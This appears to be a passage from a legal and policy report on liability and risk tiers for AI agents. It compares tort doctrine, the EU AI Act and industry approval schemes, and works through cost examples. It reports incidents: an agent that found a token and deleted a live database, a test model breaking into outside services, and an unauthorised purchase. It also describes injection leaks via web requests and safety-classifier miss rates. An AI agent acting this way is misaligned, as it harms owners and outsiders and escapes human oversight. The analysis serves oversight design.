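The legal criteria apply to an activity, so somebody has to decide what the activity is before applying them. The outcome of the petrol storage cases depended largely on that choice, and the PocketOS deletion can also be described in several ways. Anthropic developed a general-purpose model, PocketOS used a coding agent, and the agent deleted a storage volume. These activities differ in how risky, common and useful they are, so the same accident could fall under strict liability on one description and negligence on another.

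### Advanced AI as a whole

The broadest proposals treat developing the most advanced ("frontier") models as abnormally dangerous in itself. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares it to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil thinks training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common usage, at least for now, because it takes enormous computing resources. If so, whether it counts as abnormally dangerous under the Third Restatement depends on how much risk remains when developers are careful.

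*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) draws on a July 2026 incident in which a model that OpenAI was testing broke into at least four outside services, including the AI model host Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, argues that guardrails on such complex systems will always be imperfect, so nobody can fully remove the risk that advanced AI creates for digital infrastructure.

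The incident is weaker evidence for strict liability than it looks, because by Porcaro's account OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. That suggests carelessness, which negligence law already covers. The case for strict liability needs evidence about the risk that remains when a developer tests such a model carefully. The Restatement requires that risk to be highly significant, so it is not enough to show that nobody can fully remove it.

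Existing doctrine poses other obstacles. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not stolen data or lost money. The common-usage condition may also exclude frontier AI before long. Few developers train frontier models, but many people use them. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, and cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that openly available Chinese models would match the newest hacking abilities of Anthropic's models within a year and a half. If that happens, even developing such models may no longer count as uncommon.

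Another obstacle is that courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a gun manufacturer, Oregon's highest court required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself" and not to come from improper use. A comment in the Third Restatement applies the same reasoning to gun sales. By analogy, the customer who uses a model carries out the dangerous activity, not the developer that supplies it.

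The analogy works well for a model that anyone can download, because the developer loses control of it, as a gun shop loses control of a gun it has sold. It does not help a developer that runs the model itself, as OpenAI did in its tests, so internal testing may be the best candidate for strict liability. Most commercial use falls between these cases. The customer gives the instructions, but the developer runs the model on its own computers and can monitor it and cut off access. Porcaro suggests making the hosting company and the user jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full amount from either.

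Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects that AI activities are too varied for one rule, since an AI treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. Congress did make a broad classification work for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, proposes a similar scheme for AI. Under the Act, each nuclear operator buys insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own policy covers. After a sufficiently serious accident, victims have to prove only that it caused their losses. But nuclear plants are few, licensed and dangerous in much the same way, which is not true of the uses of AI.

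Putting all advanced AI in a single class would spare courts from sorting its uses. It would not help an operator assign tiers to an agent's actions, because reading a calendar and wiping a database would fall in the same class.

### Dangerous capabilities

A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to harm from a model's abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and not to harm from capabilities such as sending emails efficiently. This avoids some odd results of applying strict liability to all misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under the broader rule, the developer would have to pay for the theft because the model taught programming well.

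Ramakrishnan's main objection is that nobody can draw the line between dangerous and ordinary capabilities without making the judgments that negligence law already makes. Suppose one model can carry out a long cyberattack on a power grid by itself, another can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and a third can find them only in simple code. These abilities do not differ in any deep conceptual way. To classify them, a court would have to consider how much harm each model is likely to cause, and therefore how much caution and justification its release requires, which is already a negligence analysis.

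He is right about where the line comes from, but the same is true of older legal categories such as explosives, and Alaska's Supreme Court still preferred a flat rule for explosives. But that court had a long line of decisions to rely on, and nothing comparable exists for AI capabilities. The objection is therefore strong against judges creating the category now, but weaker against a legislature that sets a measurable threshold and revises it as models change.

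Capability is also a poor guide to the danger of a particular job. The PocketOS agent needed only the ability to send a delete command, which any coding agent has. The danger came from the access token it had found. A model capable of attacking a power grid may be used just to format spreadsheets, with no access outside a single folder. An operator that sorted its agents by capability alone would restrict the spreadsheet agent and let the PocketOS agent run.

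### One use in one setting

Henson applies the six factors of the Second Restatement to one use of AI, a program that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care. She does not claim that all AI is abnormally dangerous. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of need. Less money had historically gone to Black patients, so the program selected them less often than white patients who were no sicker. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem in 2019, and the manufacturer confirmed it on data from nearly 3.7 million patients. Adding a measure of health to the prediction reduced the bias by 84%.

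Henson finds three factors present: a high risk, great harm and a danger that reasonable care cannot remove. She accepts that hospitals are generally a suitable place for the program and that a court would probably find that its value outweighs its dangers. On common usage, she argues that a tool can be widespread without being socially accepted, because patients cannot accept a risk they have never heard of.

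Henson's finding on reasonable care depends on how the activity is defined. If it is using the program in a hospital, care does little, because doctors cannot see the national data behind the program's results. Care can do much more if the activity is designing and selling the program, since the manufacturer removed most of the bias with one change. A court that took the second view would probably apply negligence, as courts usually do when they believe care can control a risk. Henson treats the remaining 16% as unavoidable and estimates that it could harm almost four million Black patients. That estimate is unsound, because 16% is the share of the bias that remained, not the share of patients it harms.

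She also proposes a revised test for AI that drops the common usage and location factors and adds one for harms that nobody could have foreseen even with reasonable care. A court could call an activity abnormally dangerous based on that factor alone.

This reverses part of the existing law, since the Third Restatement requires a foreseeable risk. A blasting firm knows that walls may crack and can take the cost into account when it decides whether to blast. A developer cannot do that for a harm it does not foresee, though it may well know that a new model will fail in some way it has not yet identified. The new factor may not cover Henson's own example either. She accepts that a court might find the hospital program's bias foreseeable, because past spending is such an obviously flawed measure of need, and she thinks negligence may suit the case better if so.

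Classifying a use lets a court identify the people at risk and the precautions available. It also helps show who should be responsible. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is misdiagnosed, the university is the natural party to sue, because it chose that use and was careless.

A use can still be too broad to assign to one tier. "Answering customers' emails" covers both telling someone the opening hours and sending someone a stranger's medical records. A general-purpose agent may also switch from email to payments to software within an hour, and no single classification of its use will fit all three.

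### Physical harm and financial loss

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, starts from the kind of harm. For physical injuries, he would make manufacturers and the firms that deploy AI pay regardless of fault, if three conditions hold:

- the business can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else whom liability would influence;
- consumers have little reason to avoid risky products, partly because they misjudge the risks and partly because their health insurers do not charge more for using them;
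- the remaining risk strikes people separately enough for the business to insure it and include the cost in its price.

Logue thinks self-driving cars, medical AI and robots meet these conditions. He proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, in which administrators instead of courts would award benefits on fixed scales. It would replace state lawsuits over the injuries it covers.

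Financial advice fails the third condition. Suppose a robot has 10,000 users, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50,000 injury every year. The manufacturer can expect about ten injuries costing $500,000 in total, so it can add $50 to each user's annual fee. Now suppose an AI adviser recommends the same shares to 10,000 clients, and there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that all of them lose $500 each. The expected loss is again $50 per client, but an adviser that had to cover the losses would owe either nothing or $5 million each year, because it would be insuring all its clients against the same fall in the stock market.

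But physical losses can also be simultaneous, for example if a faulty software update makes thousands of cars fail on the same day. Financial losses can also be separate. If an agent occasionally sends $5,000 to the wrong account and the errors are independent, the losses are easy to insure. Logue allows for this second case by supporting strict liability when a financial AI fails to execute an instruction correctly. That rule would cover an agent that bought the wrong shares, but not one that recommended shares which later fell.

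His second condition is also less convincing for businesses than for consumers. A firm whose agent deletes the firm's own files bears the loss and has good reason to keep a backup. The condition is more convincing when the agent injures a customer who had no say in whether the firm used the agent.

Henderson and Herbosch resist a general move to strict liability. Henderson thinks that negligence and product liability are flexible enough for most new technologies, and prefers specific legislation for potential catastrophes. He also doubts that any current theory of tort law could justify a separate system for AI. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products, except for very complex systems and those that greatly benefit outsiders. Courts have long dealt with uncertain causes, for example in medical malpractice cases where a patient might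 not have recovered even with proper treatment.

Even so, Herbosch's changes could introduce some strict liability. He would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American manufacturers are liable without proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan understands a manufacturing defect as a flaw in one particular item, such as a badly assembled brake, not in a whole product line. Every copy of a model shares the same training data, so on that view poor data would be a design defect, and courts often judge designs by a test close to negligence.

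Classifying by harm works well after an accident, when the harm is known, but an operator has to assign tiers beforehand, and the same action can lead to different kinds of harm. If an agent changes an appointment in a hospital's calendar, a patient may waste an afternoon or miss a cancer treatment.

### Who is liable today

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. American courts have not decided whether software is a product and therefore subject to product liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida treated the company's chatbots as products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

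California's Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025, prohibits defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. It does not make them strictly liable, so the victim still needs a legal ground for the claim, such as negligence or a defective product.

The European Union goes further for certain kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including software. An injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used professionally. A company in PocketOS's position could not use it to recover the value of a business database.

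American negligence law has a similar gap, because it rarely requires anyone to take care against causing purely financial loss. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that tricks a customer out of money. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit fraud, and the developer did not intend any. Ramakrishnan concludes that nobody would be liable to the customer under existing negligence doctrine. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care against releasing agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. New York's highest court moved in this direction in 2023, when it let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible.

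This gap matters for agents because much of their work involves money, messages and data. An operator that based tiers on the damages it might owe in court would leave out many of the losses its agent could cause.

### The same command, different targets

Ramakrishnan describes a test in which OpenAI's Operator agent charged $31 for eggs to its user's credit card without any instruction that justified the purchase. The same mistake with an order for industrial machinery could bankrupt a small firm. Descriptions such as "make a purchase" or "delete a file" are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether the agent should ask first.

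Suppose an agent makes 10,000 deletions a year, 9,900 of them in a folder of temporary files and 100 in the firm's customer records. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a mistake. A mistake costs $10 in the temporary folder and $200,000 in the records, which have no backup. An employee's review costs $5 per deletion and catches half of the mistakes.

| Rule | Annual cost of review | Expected harm | Total |
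|---|---|---|---|
| Review no deletions | $0 | $20,099 | $20,099 |
| Review every deletion | $50,000 | $10,050 | $60,050 |
| Review only deletions of customer records | $500 | $10,099 | $10,599 |

The expected harm averages about $2 per deletion, so a $5 review looks wasteful if the firm treats all deletions alike. But 100 of them have an expected harm of $200 each. If the firm decides which deletions to review based on what is being deleted, it prevents nearly as much harm as reviewing them all, at a hundredth of the cost.

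A description can also be too precise to be useful for a tier. "Deleting the wrong database", like "storing petroleum in leaking tanks", is dangerous by definition, because it includes the mistake that the tier is supposed to prevent. The rule can rely only on facts that someone can check before the action, such as which folder the files are in, whether a tested backup exists and how much money is involved.

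The storage system is a better source for those facts than the agent. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will report that deleting it is harmless, so the same error makes the action dangerous and puts it in the wrong tier. The storage system can identify the live database by its label, regardless of the agent's error. This requires somebody to label the data correctly, and a small firm may have thousands of unlabelled files. Actions on unlabelled data should therefore start in the "ask first" tier.

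### Harmless steps that add up

Even an accurate classification of each action can miss the danger of a series. In Weil's example, an agent starts a business by stealing identities. It might register a web address, design a login page, write a polite email and send it. Honest businesses do all of these things every day, so an employee who saw each step separately could reasonably approve them all.

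A rule that checks each action separately can miss the effect of repetition. If an agent must ask before any payment over $100, it can still make 50 payments of $99 and spend $4,950 without asking. A limit on total spending solves that problem, but it doesn't prevent harm from combining different actions. For example, an agent may have permission to read customer records and open web pages. If a fraudster tricks it into putting a customer's details into the web address it requests, the agent leaks the record using only actions it was allowed to take.

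An operator cannot list every dangerous combination of actions. With 20 kinds of action, there are 400 possible sequences of two steps and 8,000 of three. It is more practical to let earlier actions change the tier of later ones. For example, once the agent has read confidential records, every outgoing message or web request could require approval until the task ends. The restriction would have to follow the data as well as the agent. Otherwise one agent could copy the records into a shared note, and another that had never opened them could send the note out.

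Courts have an easier task because they can look back at the whole sequence of actions. The test in Weil's Rhode Island bill is whether the AI system's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it. Some torts depend on a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. If a jury would infer that intention from a person's behaviour, the bill lets the jury presume that the AI had it too, though the defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

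Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine also applies to the behaviour as a whole, but the claim is still for negligence. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as conduct that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it or as conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety. Product liability law already has a similar rule for products that plainly fail.

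The doctrine would be useful partly because victims may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many specialists in advanced AI used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models. The doctrine would help much less when the agent makes a plausible mistake, such as a reasonable but wrong medical diagnosis. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify under the second definition, since nobody expects an agent in a test environment to wipe a live database.

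An operator has to judge a sequence of actions before it ends. It could ask the agent to submit a plan and have an employee approve the plan instead of each step. An employee who read "collect bank passwords by email" would refuse, even if each step looked innocent on its own. But an agent may leave the incriminating part out of its plan, much as Weil's agent covers its tracks, or depart from the plan when it meets an obstacle, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials failed. Approving the plan therefore works only if the agent's permissions stop it from doing much outside the plan.

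## Risk tiers in statutes and in current agent systems

A legal system can list the activities that count as dangerous, or it can set a general test for judges to apply. Germany lists them in separate statutes, which cover activities such as driving. Shavell notes that the German civil code itself imposes strict liability only for harm by non-domestic animals. American courts apply a general test, either the two conditions of the Third Restatement or the six factors of the Second.

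A statutory list is more predictable than a court's case-by-case judgment. A German motorist can look up the rule before setting out, whereas the fireworks company in Puyallup didn't learn which rule applied to it until four years after the accident. But if a new machine injures someone before the legislature has added it to the list, the victim has to prove fault, however dangerous the machine is. An American court can impose strict liability in the first case involving such a machine.

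Legislatures and courts also bear these costs at different times. Suppose deciding whether one kind of activity is dangerous takes $10,000 of expert work. A legislature that lists 50 activities spends $500,000 at the start. Courts spend $10,000 per lawsuit, so they spend less if only five of the activities each lead to a lawsuit, and far more if a single activity leads to hundreds. Precedent reduces the cost of repeated lawsuits, as it did for explosives in Alaska. AI agents repeat the same few actions thousands of times, which favours a list, but their tools change within months, so somebody has to keep revising the list.

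### The European Parliament's proposal of 2020

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) tried to combine a general definition with a list. It asked the European Commission to propose a regulation and attached a complete draft. Under the draft, an autonomously operating AI system is high-risk if it has a significant potential to harm people "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Whether the potential is significant depends on how severe and how likely the harm is, how autonomously the system decides, and how and where people use it. "Random" refers to who gets hurt. The preamble contrasts people on a public square, whom nobody could identify beforehand, with a patient who has agreed to surgery. American law similarly distinguishes a zoo's neighbours from its visitors.

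An operator would have been strictly liable only if its system met the definition and the Commission had put that type of system on an exhaustive list in an annex. The Commission would have reviewed the list at least every six months. Operators of listed systems would have needed insurance and could not have escaped liability by proving that they had been careful. Operators of all other systems would have been liable unless they proved that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed its updates, a reversed burden of proof like Italy's.

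The annex in the adopted text is blank. Parliament agreed on how to classify AI systems but did not classify any.

The resolution also tried to cover gaps in the list by making the operator of an unlisted system strictly liable if the system repeatedly caused serious harm. If the system was later listed, the listing would apply retroactively from the first proven incident. This protects early victims but makes liability less predictable, and predictability is the main attraction of a list. The exception appears in the resolution but not in the draft articles.

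The draft capped damages at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property and economic loss. Each cap covered everyone hurt by one operation of the system, so the families of ten people killed in one accident would have shared €2 million. A cap weakens incentives just as a lack of assets does. The $500,000 safeguard in the earlier example cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.1%. Under the cap, it would have reduced expected damages by at most €27,000 a year, even for an operator rich enough to pay for the whole disaster.

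The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. It could only ask the Commission to propose the regulation, and the Commission never did. In 2022 the Commission proposed a milder directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Parliament had also asked for product liability rules suited to software. Those became law, but they are aimed at manufacturers rather than operators.

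### The AI Act's tiers

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, restricts AI in advance and leaves compensation to other laws. The table gives the Act's tiers and dates as described in *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Listed practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| High risk, Annex III | Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2027 |
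| High risk, Annex I | AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | August 2028 |
| Transparency | Systems that must disclose something, such as chatbots | August 2026 |
| Minimal or no risk | Everything else, which the Act leaves unregulated | |

General-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, have a separate chapter that sorts them by capability.

The two high-risk dates are new and come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law postponed the duties for Annex III by 16 months and those for Annex I by 12, and added two prohibited practices. One of these, described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, concerns "nudifier" apps, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than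 real and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

The delay arose because specifying what a listed system must do was harder than naming the high-risk uses. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for detailed technical standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

One of the July amendments moves the Act a little closer to the legal criteria by narrowing the term "safety component". Under the original text, a product could be high-risk because it contained an AI safety component. Now, AI that only assists users or improves performance doesn't automatically make a product high-risk if its failure would not endanger health or safety. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* adds that AI in machinery now falls mainly under the separate rules for machines.

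The Act mostly classifies whole systems by their intended use. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk whether it is rejecting a candidate or looking up a free meeting room. The coding agent at PocketOS would probably have been in the unregulated tier, because writing software is not a listed use. An operator can therefore use the Act to determine whether it has legal duties, but not which of its agent's actions need approval.

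### Action tiers from Amazon and Stanford

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, classifies individual actions. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers: "autonomous" for low-risk, reversible actions, "notify" for medium-risk actions, and "approve" for high-risk or irreversible actions. These are almost the same as "run", "run and report" and "ask first". AWS advises operators to write the tiers as software policies that a gateway checks before the agent can act. The agent then cannot lower an action's tier by mistaking a live database for a test copy.

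AWS does not define low, medium or high risk, so each customer has to turn AWS's general test into a list. Because the test uses "or", a literal reading would require approval for any irreversible action. That would include an email confirming the time of a meeting, since nobody can unsend an email.

Stanford's *Know Your Risks* starts by classifying whole systems. The university requires staff to rate every AI system as low, moderate or high risk before they deploy it, and to update the rating as its capabilities change. The rating depends on how sensitive the data are, what the system can do and how easily someone can reverse its actions. The levels overlap because a system counts as low-risk if it has any one of several features. For example, an agent that handles only harmless data but deletes it permanently fits both the low-risk and high-risk descriptions. The cautious reading is that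 it is high-risk.

Stanford also lists kinds of action that need human approval: external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to official records. Staff can apply this list without training in risk. But it has no thresholds, so a $3 purchase needs the same approval as a $300,000 one, and emptying a temporary folder needs the same approval as deleting customer records.

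### Four tiers and 177 incidents

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) adds a fourth tier, "forbid", for catastrophic or irreversible actions, which the agent may not take unless several people authorise them. An action's tier depends on its stakes and reversibility. A finance agent, for example, may read an account balance on its own and pay a scheduled bill if it notifies the user. It needs approval for a transfer above a threshold, and it may not sign a contract with another firm. The framework also includes a still untested procedure for raising the tier when individually harmless steps are risky in combination.

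Bahidika then applied the tiers to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The April 2026 snapshot held 1,449 incidents going back to 1983. Annotators had agreed on detailed codes for 214 of them, and 177 had usable codes for both the harm and the system's autonomy. The table shows the number of incidents in each group and the tier Bahidika's scoring assigned.

| Autonomy | No harm | Harm issue | Near miss | Actual harm |
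|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78, auto | 2, auto | 3, notify | 15, forbid |
| Medium | 10, auto | 3, notify | 3, approve | 11, forbid |
| High | 31, auto | 3, notify | 3, approve | 15, forbid |

121 incidents fell under "auto", 9 under "notify", 6 under "approve" and 41 under "forbid". Bahidika argues that the framework would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in 26 of the 41 "forbid" incidents, because those systems had medium or high autonomy.

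That conclusion doesn't follow, because the scoring uses the harm that occurred. If an autonomous car runs a red light, the scoring assigns "approve" when the car narrowly misses a pedestrian and "forbid" when it hits one. A rule that forbids exactly the actions that turned out badly would prevent all the harm, but an operator has to choose the tier before knowing the outcome.

The scoring also replaces reversibility, one of the framework's two criteria, with autonomy. It puts the other 15 harmful incidents under "forbid", but the analysis of what the framework would have prevented puts them under "notify". A catalogue of incidents contains few of the actions that went well, so it cannot show how much useful work the tiers would block.

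The annotators' codes led to the same tier fairly often. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 between pairs of annotators, though one pair had only eight incidents in common. Bahidika calls the pilot exploratory and acknowledges several limits, including that it had no separate test sample and assumed perfect enforcement. The pilot provides reasonable evidence that people can sort past incidents consistently, but almost no evidence that the tiers prevent harm.

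### When OpenAI and Anthropic want a person to decide

OpenAI has sorted agent actions for some time. For Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, it considered how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could reverse it, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*. Its later guide for software developers, OpenAI's *Computer use*, has three levels of confirmation:

- The user must take over for the last step of a password change and for bypassing a browser's safety warning.
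- The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, changes permissions, sends or posts something, completes a payment, installs newly downloaded software or takes a medical-care action.
- Permission in the original instructions is enough for logging in to a site the user named, uploading files, or moving and renaming them.

The guide recommends asking the user for permission as late as possible, after the agent has done all the safe work. This way, waiting for an answer delays less work, and the user can judge a specific action. The guide also tells developers to accept permission only from the user, never from a web page or an email. A later version states the rule more briefly and refers developers to separate guidance on confirmation. In it, OpenAI asks them to let users decide on purchases, on sending data and on anything destructive or hard to undo, and to limit the agent's steps,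 time or cost.

Written rules of this kind work only as well as they are enforced. OpenAI's policy for Operator required safeguards before a purchase, but Operator bought $31 worth of eggs without being told to. AWS's gateway would be a better safeguard, provided it can detect a purchase.

Anthropic has gone further and replaced most human approvals with an automated check, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in three steps. Reading and searching files need no check because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also need no check, because people can review them through version control, which keeps earlier copies. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block the action. It has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, disabling logs, bypassing review or searching for credentials. Searching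 for credentials resembles what the PocketOS agent did just before the deletion. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

The classifier can apply a general test much faster than a court, which needs months to decide whether one activity is dangerous. It assesses each command in context before the command runs. If the classifier is accurate enough, operators can therefore use a list for the clearest cases and a general test for the rest.

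### How often people and classifiers err

In the sample where only 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible, Anthropic also found that a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. That share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users accept 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% reported in the company's earlier article. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands.

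Anthropic tested this more directly by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These figures weaken the case for "ask first". In an earlier example, checking a $5,000 payment cost a dollar and caught half of the errors, which removed $5 of expected harm. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors removes $1.36, and one who catches 5% removes 50 cents, less than the check costs. The catch rate for payments may well be higher, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose from a mistake, and a bookkeeper protecting the firm's own money has more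 reason to pay attention. Anthropic was also defending a product change, since the classifier replaced manual approval as the default on most of its individual and team subscriptions in August.

The classifier's error rate depends heavily on the test. In the experiment, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which the classifier missed 81%.

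The tests are not comparable, but the pattern makes sense because consent is harder to judge when a request is ambiguous than when a command is clearly dangerous. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Someone who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history.

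The classifier blocks some harmless actions and misses some dangerous ones, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. A fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecks the actions the first one flags, which lowers the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
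|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 848 | 1.3 |
| Both stages | 40 | 3.4 |

The second stage avoids about 800 false alarms and lets through about two more dangerous actions. By the Hand formula, if a false alarm costs $1 in lost time, the second stage is worth using only if a missed dangerous action does less than about $390 of harm. An operator whose agent can reach a production database might prefer the first stage alone. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the threshold would be nearly $8,000. Operators therefore need to know how often their agents attempt dangerous actions before they can set the classifier sensibly.

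### The schemes and the legal criteria

The table compares the schemes with the criteria from tort law and safety regulation. "Partly" means the criterion affects an action's tier only in some cases, or the scheme has a separate rule for it that does not affect the tier.

| Scheme | Severity | Reversibility | Residual risk | Volume | Value | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 proposal | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
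| AI Act | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| AWS | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Stanford | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Bahidika | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

A strength of the AI Act is that Article 7 lists the factors the Commission must weigh when it adds a use to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. They include how widely the system is used, how much good it does and whether other laws already reduce the risk. These factors affect only what goes on the list, so a firm whose system is listed cannot escape the high-risk tier by showing that the system is unusually valuable.

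All the schemes are based partly on severity and reversibility, but most leave out precautions that have already made an action safer. Under Stanford's list, a deletion needs approval even if the firm has a tested backup. Anthropic's exemption for edits under version control is closer to the legal idea of residual risk, and so is Bahidika's suggestion that an operator can lower an action's tier by having the agent stage its changes or keep deleted files recoverable.

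Three of the schemes limit the volume of actions separately from their tiers. Stanford uses rate limits, Bahidika uses budgets for the agent's actions, and OpenAI uses caps on steps, time or cost. This makes sense because a tier applies to one action at a time. AWS's guidance on tiers has no such limit, so thousands of low-risk messages could all run as "autonomous".

None of the agent schemes considers how much value an action loses when it is delayed. AWS recommends sending the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default if no reviewer answers in time. For the agent that disconnects servers, it isn't obvious which default is safe, because disconnecting a server or leaving it connected can harm outsiders.

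Only the 2020 proposal deals with ability to pay, by requiring insurance. The agent schemes understandably omit it, because they mainly guide people who build or run agents. An operator that could not pay for a disaster has little financial reason to restrict its agent for that reason, so it is likely to leave ability to pay out of its tiers unless an insurer, a large customer or a regulator insists.

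## Classifying six agent actions by the legal criteria

Suppose a contractor that maintains electricity substations uses AI agents for office work and some of its engineering. The agents read public web pages, edit shared staff documents, email outsiders in the firm's name and pay suppliers. They also change who can log in to a live database of the electricity company's household customers, and switch equipment in substations. The firm has $5 million in assets, enough to pay for the worst mistake in any of these actions except switching substation equipment.

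### Assumed figures

Every figure in this table is an assumption. The precautions do not rely on a person reviewing each action, because the aim is to decide whether a person should review it.

| Action | Precaution | Expected harm without it | Chance and size of loss with it | Expected harm with it | Actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page | Keep confidential data and passwords out of the session | $2 | 1 in 500,000, $10,000 | $0.02 | 200,000 |
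| Edit a shared document | Version history | $10 | 1 in 50, $50 | $1 | 10,000 |
| Email an outsider | Automatic check of the address | $5 | 1 in 500, $500 | $1 | 10,000 |
| Make an irrevocable payment | Pay only known accounts | $50 | 1 in 500, $5,000 | $10 | 2,000 |
| Change access rights | New rights expire after a day | $1,000 | 1 in 1,000, $200,000 | $200 | 500 |
| Switch substation equipment | Interlocks, which block the most dangerous moves | $50,000 | 1 in 10,000, $50 million | $5,000 | 100 |

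Two of the actions also benefit outsiders. Each email is worth $3 to its recipient, for example because it confirms when an engineer will call, and each switching operation is worth $200 to households because their power returns sooner.

The precaution for web pages guards against the leak described earlier, in which confidential data escapes through web addresses. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when different approval rules would have stopped the agent. It identified the harmful action in 29 runs where an attack had succeeded. A rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have stopped 18 of these actions. A rule that also covered web requests made after the agent had read data would have stopped all 29, and would have added only nine requests for approval to the 1,895 in harmless runs. The runs all came from one older model,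 and 18 other successful attacks were too unclear to include, but the result suggests that this protection adds few requests for approval.

Version history can't always reverse an error safely. Waghmare and Sufi also tested ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. When a colleague had changed the file in the meantime, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. Merging the versions preserved that work in the four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both had changed the same line, the merge stopped without undoing anything. An error that someone notices late therefore costs more to repair, so the table puts the loss at $50, compared with $5 if someone notices the same day.

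### The cheapest tier and who should pay

The cost of a tier is the harm that remains, plus employees' time, plus any loss from waiting. Reading a notice costs 20 cents in employee time. Approval costs $1 for each of the first four actions and $10 for an access change. Approving switching costs $1,000 because an engineer in the electricity company's control room has to simulate the operation first. Waiting costs 10 cents for a page or an edit, 20 cents for an email, $2 for a payment, $5 for an access change and $100 for switching.

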